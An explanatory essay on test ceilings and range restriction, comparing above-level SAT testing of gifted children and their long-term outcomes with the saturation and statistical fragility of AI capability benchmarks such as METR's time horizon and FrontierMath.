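The evidence that harder tests separate able children is strong. Camilla Benbow and Leroy Wolins, writing in the same collection, analysed the answers of 8,879 seventh-graders who took the SAT's mathematics section in January 1981 after scoring at or above the 97th percentile on an ordinary achievement test. On the average item, about 40% of the boys and 33% of the girls answered correctly, compared with 51% and 42% of the high-school boys and girls for whom the test was written. This left plenty of room for higher scores. An item that a child has a 33% to 40% chance of answering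 correctly gives about nine-tenths of its maximum information, so the claim about precision also holds for most of these pupils.

It is less clear whether the test measures the same ability in both age groups. Benbow and Wolins found a correlation of 0.95 between the items' difficulty for seventh-graders and for high-school students, and concluded that the test worked about equally well for both. But nine of the 59 items were easier for the seventh-graders, although the older students did better overall. These nine seemed to need abstract reasoning more than advanced knowledge. In the analysis of variance, individual items favoured one age group or the other by nearly as much as the groups differed overall. A correlation of 0.95 shows that hard items are mostly hard for both groups, but it allows differences of this size.

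Lola Minor and Benbow applied factor analysis, which looks for groups of items on which the same people tend to do well, to the same data. Arithmetic, algebra and geometry items formed similar groups at both ages. The three skills were more closely related among high-school students (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) than among seventh-graders (0.84 to 0.92), who relied more on arithmetic. A statistical model in which the items measured both age groups in the same units fitted noticeably worse than one that let the units differ. Minor and Benbow advise against interpreting a seventh-grader's score as one would a high-school student's. A 12-year-old and a 17-year-old who both score 600 may have reached that score in different ways.

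Benbow and Stanley saw an advantage in giving younger children a test meant for older students. A 17-year-old can solve an algebra problem by recalling a method, while a 12-year-old who has never studied algebra has to reason it out, so the test may be a purer measure of reasoning for the younger child. That holds only for children who haven't learned the material, and an able child can learn algebra from a parent or a book.

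Schooling can also affect a pupil's above-level score. In *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016) compared gifted middle-school pupils with high-school students of similar ability, as measured by a separate intelligence test. The high-school students answered the SAT's mathematics items faster and knew more of the content. Most items functioned similarly in the two groups, but the researchers warn that a local curriculum or a child's own schooling can change how some items function. On a timed test, a pupil from a school that starts algebra early could outscore an equally able pupil from one that doesn't. The second pupil's score may therefore underestimate their ability for a reason unrelated to the test's ceiling.

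The case for better teaching rests on results such as those from the Northwestern summer courses, where pupils performed as well as students four to six years older after three weeks of intensive instruction. The courses evidently suited them, but these results don't show that the SAT chose the pupils better than, say, a mathematics teacher with a set of hard problems would have. Follow-up studies give better evidence that the scores are meaningful, since differences within the top 1% at age 13 predicted achievement ten years later.

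### Which items a child gets right

A talent search that uses classical scoring counts right answers, so it treats all children with the same total alike. Item response scoring can separate them because it uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* (LeBeau, Assouline and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on above-level tests of mathematics, reading and science taken by 1,893 high-achieving pupils in grades 4 to 6, and examined how the choice of method could affect which pupils count as ready for advanced courses.

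In a hypothetical test, all 20 items have a difficulty of 2, but ten discriminate sharply (a = 1.5) and ten weakly (a = 0.5). Two children each get 15 right. The first gets nine of the sharp items and six of the weak ones, and the second gets six sharp and nine weak. The maximum-likelihood estimates of their abilities are 3.3 and 2.6 respectively, a gap of about 11 IQ points.

That gap is only as reliable as the values of a. If they were estimated from the older students the test was written for, and an algebra item works differently for children who have never studied algebra, the scoring will give some answers too much weight. The method also can't separate children with perfect scores, because they all have the same pattern of answers.

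### The floor of a harder test

A test can also be too hard. If all 20 items have a difficulty of 5 instead of 2, the standard error for a child of ability 5 falls from 1.05 to 0.45, but for a child of ability 2 it rises from 0.45 to 1.05. That child would get every item wrong 38% of the time, and a score of zero is as uninformative as a perfect one. The floor is higher on a multiple-choice test because guessing gets some items right. On the 1981 form of the SAT's mathematics section, guessing on every item would have produced about 13 right answers out of 59.

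Talent searches avoid most of this because they screen with an easier test first. Without such a screen, a school has to spread its items across a range of difficulties. Ten items at a difficulty of 2 and ten at 5 give a standard error of about 0.58 for every child with an ability between 2 and 5, which is worse than a test aimed at the child's level but much better than one aimed at the wrong level. An adaptive test can aim at each child's level, but the hardest items written for it still set its ceiling.

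## Ceilings in tests of AI agents

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, hit a ceiling of this kind in 2026. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a statistical model predicts the agent will complete with a given probability, usually 50%.

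### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives two examples: training a classifier takes about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

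METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. They start each task without prior context, so METR likens their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the average.

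Each agent then tries every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. The fit chooses h and β separately for each agent. This is the two-parameter logistic model of item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. In a school test the discrimination belongs to the item, but here β belongs to the agent. The larger it is, the more steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

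When t equals h, p is 0.5, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon for any other probability is

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6. So the same agent can handle a day and a half of work or little more than an hour of it, depending on how often it has to succeed.

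At task lengths near its 50% horizon, an agent may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

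### Running out of long tasks

METR's task suite had few long tasks from the start. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* called for much longer tasks.

By then Opus 4.6 had used up much of the added headroom. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and METR more often had to guess how long those take. Still, Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In January Cotra's median forecast for the longest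 horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, which by early March looked much too low.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the same month. The Decoder reported an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR does not give precise estimates above that length.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Suppose a model can reliably do half of all tasks of this length and none of the others. On five of these tasks chosen at random, it has a 19% chance of solving at least four and a 19% chance of solving at most one. So the model will look much stronger or much weaker than it is more than a third of the time.

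The interval for Mythos lies inside the one for Opus 4.6. This makes the two models look more alike than the data imply, because both took the same tasks and share much of the error from the choice of tasks. METR maintained that the suite could still identify a much more capable model, but it could no longer measure how much more capable. As with a child who gets every item right, the lower limit was still informative, while the upper limit depended mostly on assumptions.

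### How failures on easy tasks raised the estimate

In March, METR's Alexander Barry tested those assumptions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR had just corrected a fitting error that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed the easiest tasks, which take a person less than 15 minutes. In the most surprising test, Barry changed all of these failures to successes and fitted the curve again. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to a little over 2 hours.

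The table shows approximately what happened to the curve, using the values of h and β that match those horizons:

| Length of task | Original results (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Short failures removed (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The fitting procedure picks the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so a failure has a large effect on the fit if the curve gives it almost no chance of happening. If a curve predicts success 99.9% of the time, one failure counts against it as much as ten failures on tasks with a 50% chance of success. A flatter curve fits better when there are some failures on short tasks, but it also falls more slowly on long ones. Hard tasks should hold down that end of the curve, but METR's suite has none longer than 30 hours.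 Careless slips therefore raised the headline estimate, whereas on a school test they lower a child's score.

Other models' 50% horizons hardly changed in this test, because those horizons were further from the end of the suite. Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gives every model the same slope and puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

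The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the suite is public, so those tasks could have been in a model's training data. Excluding them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from a few machine learning problems that require the agent to optimize a program's performance. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of these problems, while Opus 4.5 failed every time.

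This might be a sign of leaked answers, which would exaggerate the model's ability. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere. Barry suspects that the model really is good at this kind of work and that the suite has too few long tasks to average out such strengths. If so, the 12-hour figure reflects its skill at one kind of problem more than its skill at day-long software tasks in general.

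### When the task lengths are wrong

The curve treats each task's length as exact, although people differ a lot in how long they take. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where no one completed a task, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four.

Errors of this size affect the two horizons differently. Kelley's formula, which adjusts a child's observed score towards the average, also works for task lengths. Suppose true task lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one hour, with 80% of tasks between about 5 minutes and 13 hours. If a researcher estimates that a task takes 20 hours, the best guess at its true length is about 10.5 hours. If four people have completed it in 20 hours on average, the best guess is about 18 hours. The tasks with the longest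 labels in the suite are therefore likely to be shorter than labelled, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

The estimated 80% horizon is usually too low. On the steeper curve in the table, the true 80% horizon is about 2.1 hours. If half the tasks labelled 2.1 hours really take four times as long and half take a quarter as long, the agent will solve about 52% of the long ones and 94% of the short ones, an average of 73%. Its success rate is 28 points below 80% on the underestimated tasks but only 14 points above it on the overestimated ones, because its success rate on short tasks was already high. The fitted curve will therefore drop below 80% at too short a task length.

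To estimate the total effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Both estimates are uncertain. Adding about as much error as the lengths already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere between zero and 60% for the leading models.

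In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) identified an error in the other direction. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. If someone gives up after ten hours, the attempt shows that the task is hard but doesn't increase its recorded length. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, roughly enough to cancel Barry's correction for random error. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were all too fast or all too slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

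The doubling time of the horizon, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the task lengths are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they should and the chart would understate recent growth. Forecasters can work with a reliable doubling time, but a developer deciding whether a model has passed a fixed level needs the horizon itself, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

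### Equal steps on the chart

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the first was much easier. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder by the same amount each time its length doubles. They replaced that assumption with a flexible function f:

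log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t),

where α is the ability of the AI system and β is the same for all systems. The data determine the shape of f, which can rise or stay level but never fall. In a fuller version of the model, each task has its own difficulty, which the statisticians infer from the systems' successes and failures. Length predicts that difficulty only on average, and related tasks can be harder or easier as a group.

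The fuller model also accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts. A system's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected under METR's assumptions. As with Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, rerunning the five longest tasks can't substitute for adding new ones.

The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, however long they take a person. If the function were perfectly flat there, the slightest gain in ability would raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. That is nearly four doublings, which would look like more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and the predictions improved on all 12 measures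 they used.

Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all the curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes estimates near the ceiling. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability α, the result matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore track growing ability well but have part of its axis mislabeled.

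But nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again, perhaps because a month-long project is mostly a series of steps that a model capable of week-long projects can already do. A small improvement would then lengthen the horizon sharply. If the line steepened instead, the horizon would barely move while ability kept growing, and a developer who watched only the horizon might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

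Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes the objection more general. Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale with equal units, such as degrees Celsius for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units. IQ does not clearly have them either. Its points reflect how rare a score is in the population, so the step from 145 to 160 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 100 to 115. Unequal units matter less for a yes-or-no decision, which depends only on whether a model is above or below a threshold.

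### The longer suite of November 2026

METR released its successor suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some are more open-ended.

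*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the leading models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. The new test suite has a higher ceiling than the old one, which could not have supported an estimate of a week.

The weak point is the human completion times, most of which are now estimates. In the old suite, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. If the new estimates are as rough as the old ones, a task labelled as a month's work could easily take a week. Week-long horizons probably indicate the general scale of the work correctly, but they are a poor basis for comparing two models whose horizons differ by less than a factor of two.

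Timing people instead would be very expensive. A suite meant to last a year at the current rate of progress needs tasks about ten times as long as today's horizon, or some 400 hours each. Thirty such tasks, with four attempts at each as was typical in METR's old suite, would take 48,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work. Many people could share the job, but each attempt would still last ten weeks, and by then the leading horizon would have grown by more than half. METR also cannot make a long task by joining short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

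METR has the most trouble with tasks that no program can score. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff score the designs. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. The staff still found none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room for higher scores, but there are only a few of them, and METR can't yet tell how quickly models will improve.

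OpenAI reported the same week that its models do less well on the real jobs its employees give them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Using internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the investor and author Ramez Naam estimated the 80% horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave about 5 and 11 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios are rough, since they compare different kinds of work and rely on extrapolation. But they suggest that a time horizon can understate a model's ability on checkable tasks, because of the ceiling, and also greatly overstate its ability in an ordinary job.

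METR has also begun to use other evidence for decisions about danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal company information, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

### FrontierMath: from floor to ceiling in 14 months

A mathematics test went from too hard to too easy even faster. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the strongest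 systems or show the limit of their ability.

A rise like this would take much longer on METR's tasks. Even on the steeper of the two curves for Opus 4.6, an agent's horizon would have to double about ten times for its success rate on tasks of a fixed length to rise from 5% to 97.6%, which would take more than three years at one doubling every four months. Perhaps AI systems improved faster at mathematics than at software. The Tier 4 problems may also have been more similar in difficulty than METR's tasks, so that a system able to solve some could soon solve nearly all. Epoch's revision of the problems makes the comparison less exact, but it can hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points.

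If ability rose steadily on the logistic scale, the best score was between 20% and 80% for only about six months. Outside that range, the test was much less useful for telling the leading systems apart. METR included tasks ranging from one second to 30 hours, so it could use its suite to track AI systems from 2019 to 2026, but the suite had few tasks at any one level for measuring them precisely.

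A percentage score also doesn't show where a test's ceiling is. In the spring of 2026, METR could give its ceiling as tasks that take humans about 16 hours. A score of 97.6% on Tier 4 can't be converted into a similar measure of difficulty, and only a mathematician who knows the problems can judge how hard the next set should be.

### Harder tasks without an older group

A talent search uses a harder test that was made for older students. By the time a 12-year-old took the SAT, many thousands of older students had taken it, and their answers had established how hard each item was and what a given score meant. Similarly, professionals did METR's tasks of up to a day or so before AI agents did, and the scale is based on how long the professionals took.

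The comparison needs a check on whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, just as Benbow and Wolins checked whether SAT items that were hard for high-school students were also hard for seventh-graders. For METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, except for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found human time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

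Tasks that last weeks have few human completion times to serve as the older group does in gifted testing, so estimates mostly take their place. An alternative is to calibrate tasks by how AI systems perform on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory to put many benchmarks and AI systems on one scale, based only on which systems succeed at which tasks. It needs no human times, but its units have no meaning outside the index. It also can't place tasks that every system fails, which are the ones that matter most for raising a ceiling. Such tasks have no finite difficulty estimate, just as a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability. The index can place them only after some system has begun to solve them, when the capability already exists.

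Above-level testing makes room for higher scores and shows what those scores mean. Longer tasks also make room for higher scores, but they only partly show what the scores mean. This gap matters less for a dangerous-capability evaluation than for a school, which wants to know how far ahead a child is so that it can choose the right course. A developer may only need to know whether a model can take over a well-defended test network, and how many hours a person would have needed is secondary. The developer still needs a way to recognise success. A computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have found, but METR has to ask its own staff whether a model has designed a good evaluation.

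## Predicting extreme ability from a narrow range of scores

A harder test can spread out the scores of the strongest test-takers, but the differences it reveals are useful only if they predict something outside the test. Psychologists usually check this by correlating test scores with a later outcome, such as university grades. A correlation of 1 means the outcome rises with the scores in an exact straight line, and a correlation of 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship.

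Range restriction can make a correlation misleading. If a university admits only applicants with high scores on an entrance test, those scores may correlate weakly with its students' grades, even though the test would have predicted grades well across all the applicants.

### How selection weakens a correlation

The psychologist Robert Thorndike published three equations for range restriction in 1949. Case II is by far the most widely used, according to Le and Schmidt (2006). It can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

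Measure the test score x and the outcome y as distances from the population average, in population SDs. If y rises with x along a straight line, then

y = rx + e,

where r is the correlation and e is an error with variance 1 − r². Now keep only people with high scores, so that the SD of x falls from 1 to u. Choosing people by x alone changes neither the slope of the line nor the size of the errors around it, so the variance of the outcome in the selected group is r²u² + 1 − r². A correlation equals the slope times the SD of x, divided by the SD of y:

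r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.80 and u = 0.40, the top of the fraction is 0.32 and the bottom is √0.4624 = 0.68, so r′ = 0.47. The test explains 64% of the variance in the outcome across the whole population but only 22% in the selected group.

On a bell curve, a u of 0.40 is roughly what remains after a school picks its top tenth:

| Group | u | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.80 |
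| Top half | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The predictions for individuals are as accurate as before. Ten extra points on the test still predict the same gain, and the typical error is still 0.6 of an SD. But the selected people differ less from one another, so the same error is larger relative to those differences. An IQ test is less reliable in a selective school for the same reason.

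### Why correcting for selection is risky at the top

Researchers often have to work backwards, because they know the outcomes only of the people a school or employer accepted. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, the manual page for a statistics program, gives the reversed formula. If r is now the correlation in the selected group and k is the full SD divided by the restricted one, the correlation in the whole population is

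R = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

With k = 2.5, the formula restores a correlation of 0.47 to 0.80, but the corrected value still has sampling error. With 50 people, the 95% confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.66 before correction and 0.49 to 0.91 after.

The formula also makes three assumptions that are doubtful at the extremes: that the relationship is a straight line, that the errors are equally large at every score, and that the selector used only the measured score.

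Suppose an outcome rises with test scores up to the 90th percentile and then levels off. In the example above, the correlation for the whole population would fall only from 0.80 to 0.76, while the correlation within the top tenth would fall from 0.48 to zero. Someone with data on everybody could easily miss this and conclude that the test still predicts the outcome among the top scorers.

The relationship between scores and outcomes can also steepen at high scores. *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics* (2010) used five years of student records from the University of Oregon. Students with SAT mathematics scores below about 600 had very little chance of a record good enough for graduate school in physics or mathematics. History, English, sociology and biology had no such threshold. When outcomes are nearly flat across most of the scale and rise near the top, a straight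 line fitted to everyone will understate how much high scores matter.

Unequal prediction errors have a similar effect. If careers vary more among the top tenth, so that the errors there are 50% larger, the correlation in that group is 0.34 instead of 0.48. Selecting people for qualities the test doesn't measure can lower the correlation further. A university that also interviews applicants will take low scorers only if they are impressive in other ways, so its low scorers will do better than their scores predict.

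Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the correction formula can still hold for some relationships that are neither straight nor equally scattered. But a researcher who has data only on the selected group can't see the relationship outside it, and so can't tell whether the formula holds. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warns that selection can make curvature and unequal scatter worse.

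### Does more ability matter within the top 1%?

On a bell curve, half of the top 1% are within four IQ points of the cutoff. This narrow range would weaken correlations between scores and outcomes among very able people even if more ability still mattered. Weak correlations in this group are therefore poor evidence for the view, held by many writers, that more ability no longer matters above some threshold.

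In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) write that a fair test of the idea needs a measure with a high enough ceiling, a large sample, several outcomes that are rare or have high ceilings, and enough years for careers to develop. The two psychologists direct the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in 1971 and which follows children from the talent searches into adulthood.

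Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, compare three groups who took the SAT at about 12 or 13:

| Years identified | Members | Ability | Mean SAT mathematics score (males, females) | Doctorate by age 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 2,188 | top 1 in 100 | 537, 505 | 24% |
| 1976–1979 | 778 | top 1 in 200 | 567, 519 | 31% |
| 1980–1983 | 501 | top 1 in 10,000 | 729, 732 | 51% |

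The doctorates include PhDs, law degrees and medical degrees, and about 1% of Americans earn one of these degrees. The last row shows the scores and doctorates of the 293 people who reached 700 in mathematics.

The groups were born in different years, so something other than ability might explain the differences. Lubinski and Benbow therefore also divided each of the first two groups into quarters by mathematics score. The top quarter averaged 620 and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had earned more doctorates, more PhDs in science and technology, and more patents than the bottom quarter. More of them also had high incomes or tenure at a top-50 American university.

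The 2021 article repeats the comparison with more than 2,300 people from the top 1%, using mathematics and verbal scores together. More than 25 years after the test, doctorates, scientific or literary publications, patents and incomes in the top 5% were again more common in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population, in which about 1% of people hold a patent and fewer than 1% have a scientific publication.

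Patents and academic posts were also common among the most able children. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues followed 380 people from the top 1 in 10,000 and compared them with 586 graduate students from leading American science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, 14.5% of the first group had patents, as did 26.6% of the graduate students, who had already chosen technical careers. The two groups had similar success in getting posts at leading universities.

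An ordinary school test could not have produced these findings. The children would have scored so close to its maximum that the quarters would have differed by little more than luck, and the results would have seemed to show that extra ability doesn't matter. Even the SAT worked only because the children were young; by high school, both the top and the bottom quarter were scoring near its maximum. The psychologist Matthew Makel told the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center that the same test, taken a year or two later, would not have distinguished the most able children from many of their peers.

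### Opportunity, selection and small numbers

In a 2005 letter to the journal Science, 79 scientists and university administrators wrote that little evidence linked the very highest test scores to more successful scientific careers, because too many other factors are involved. Lubinski and Benbow reply that their follow-ups refute this. Their evidence is stronger on average outcomes, but the letter was right that other factors matter. Even among people selected as the top 1 in 10,000, more than four in five had no patent.

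Opportunity is one of those factors. The talent searches gave high scorers access to faster courses, which could explain part of their success. Lubinski and Benbow point to later work that found similar differences after controlling for education level and university quality. This is a demanding check, since ability helps people get into good universities, but it can't rule out the influence of wealth or coaching before the age of 12. They also conclude in their review that enough special teaching raises the chance of an exceptional career.

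The children in the study were not a random sample of able children. The first group came mostly from Maryland, and critics told Nature that talent searches overlook many able pupils in poor and rural districts. Differences found among these children could still be real, but they may not apply to children who never took part.

The doctorate figures are also incomplete, covering 1,383 of the 2,188 people in the first group and 592 of the 778 in the second. If none of the missing people had earned a doctorate, the rates would be 15% and 24%, and the gap between the groups would be slightly larger than the published one.

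*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel, 2016) repeated the study of the ablest children with 259 people from a separate talent search at Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 7.5% had tenure and 9% held patents. The figures for 320 comparable members of the original study were 44%, 11.3% and 15%. The replication makes it unlikely that the original group was a fluke, though both groups consist of children whose families or schools entered them for a talent search.

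Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports that only 18 participants in one follow-up reached tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at top-50 universities. Their average mathematics score at 13 was 697 and the lowest was 580. If such scores have an SD of about 80 points, the standard error of this average is about 19, so it is clearly higher than the averages of 505 to 567 in the two larger groups. But 18 people are far too few to show whether a child who scores 750 has better prospects than one who scores 700. Counting patents instead of people doesn't solve this, because one person can hold many patents, and one member of the Duke group holds 43.

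Measuring a second ability can improve prediction more than measuring the first one more finely. In the late 1970s, 563 of the participants also took spatial reasoning tests designed for high-school seniors. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a publication in a refereed journal. Their SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variance in the fields where they made these contributions, and adding the spatial scores raised this to 18%.

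### Old and new AI models in one correlation

AI benchmark scores also span a narrow range at the top. The newsletter Understanding AI reports five OpenAI models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge released in 2020: 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. The standard deviation is 25 points across all five models and 1.6 across the last three. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, because errors in the questions prevent models from honestly scoring much above 93%.

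But leading models can have similar scores even when a test has no ceiling. In Epoch AI's capability index, five successive leaders from October 2025 to March 2026 scored between 150.3 and 158.6, with an SD of about 3, and neighbouring models' margins of error overlap. If scores for all models had an SD of 15 and correlated at 0.90 with success at some dangerous task, u would be 3/15, or 0.20, and Thorndike's formula would give a correlation of 0.38 among the leaders.

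No published study seems to report benchmark correlations both for all models and for the leading ones, so this drop is calculated rather than measured. Measuring it would be hard because, with ten leading models, an observed correlation of 0.38 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.81.

The real drop could be larger, because time affects both scores. Across all pupils in a school, shoe size correlates with reading ability, since older pupils have bigger feet and read better. Among pupils of the same age, the correlation may be zero. AI models have improved at almost everything from one generation to the next, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across generations, even if skill at one has nothing to do with skill at the other. Thorndike's formula can't correct for this because it assumes the slope is the same in both groups.

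A developer can therefore judge a new model less reliably than the correlation across all models suggests. That correlation can show that a 2026 model is more dangerous than a 2022 model, which is already clear, but it is little help in determining which of two current models is closer to a threshold.

### From knowledge tests to what novices can do

In biology, knowledge tests are used as a proxy for how much a model helps someone with little training, and leading models score similarly on many of them. Even a large difference between two models' scores might not mean a large difference in how much they help a beginner, who has to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do practical work.

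A randomized trial measures that help directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials in which novices attempt a simulated task with or without access to a model, and researchers compare the two groups' success rates. Because researchers assign access at random, they don't have to assume how knowledge scores relate to real help.

Trials can also miss effects on rare abilities, because few novices may succeed with or without a model's help. Suppose a model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. A trial with 75 people in each group would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 430 people in each group. A null result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a model gives no help, just as 18 professors are too few to establish what happens above a score of 700.

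A handful of trials also cannot show how well knowledge tests predict real effects. A trial of one model, however many people take part, adds only one point to a graph of knowledge scores against how much the model helped. A developer would need trials of many models, including weak ones, to fit a line, and would still have to assume that the line stays straight for models stronger than any tested.

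### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that can't run out of questions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values are better for both. There is no fixed top score. The loss can't reach zero because text is never fully predictable, but nobody knows exactly how low it can go.

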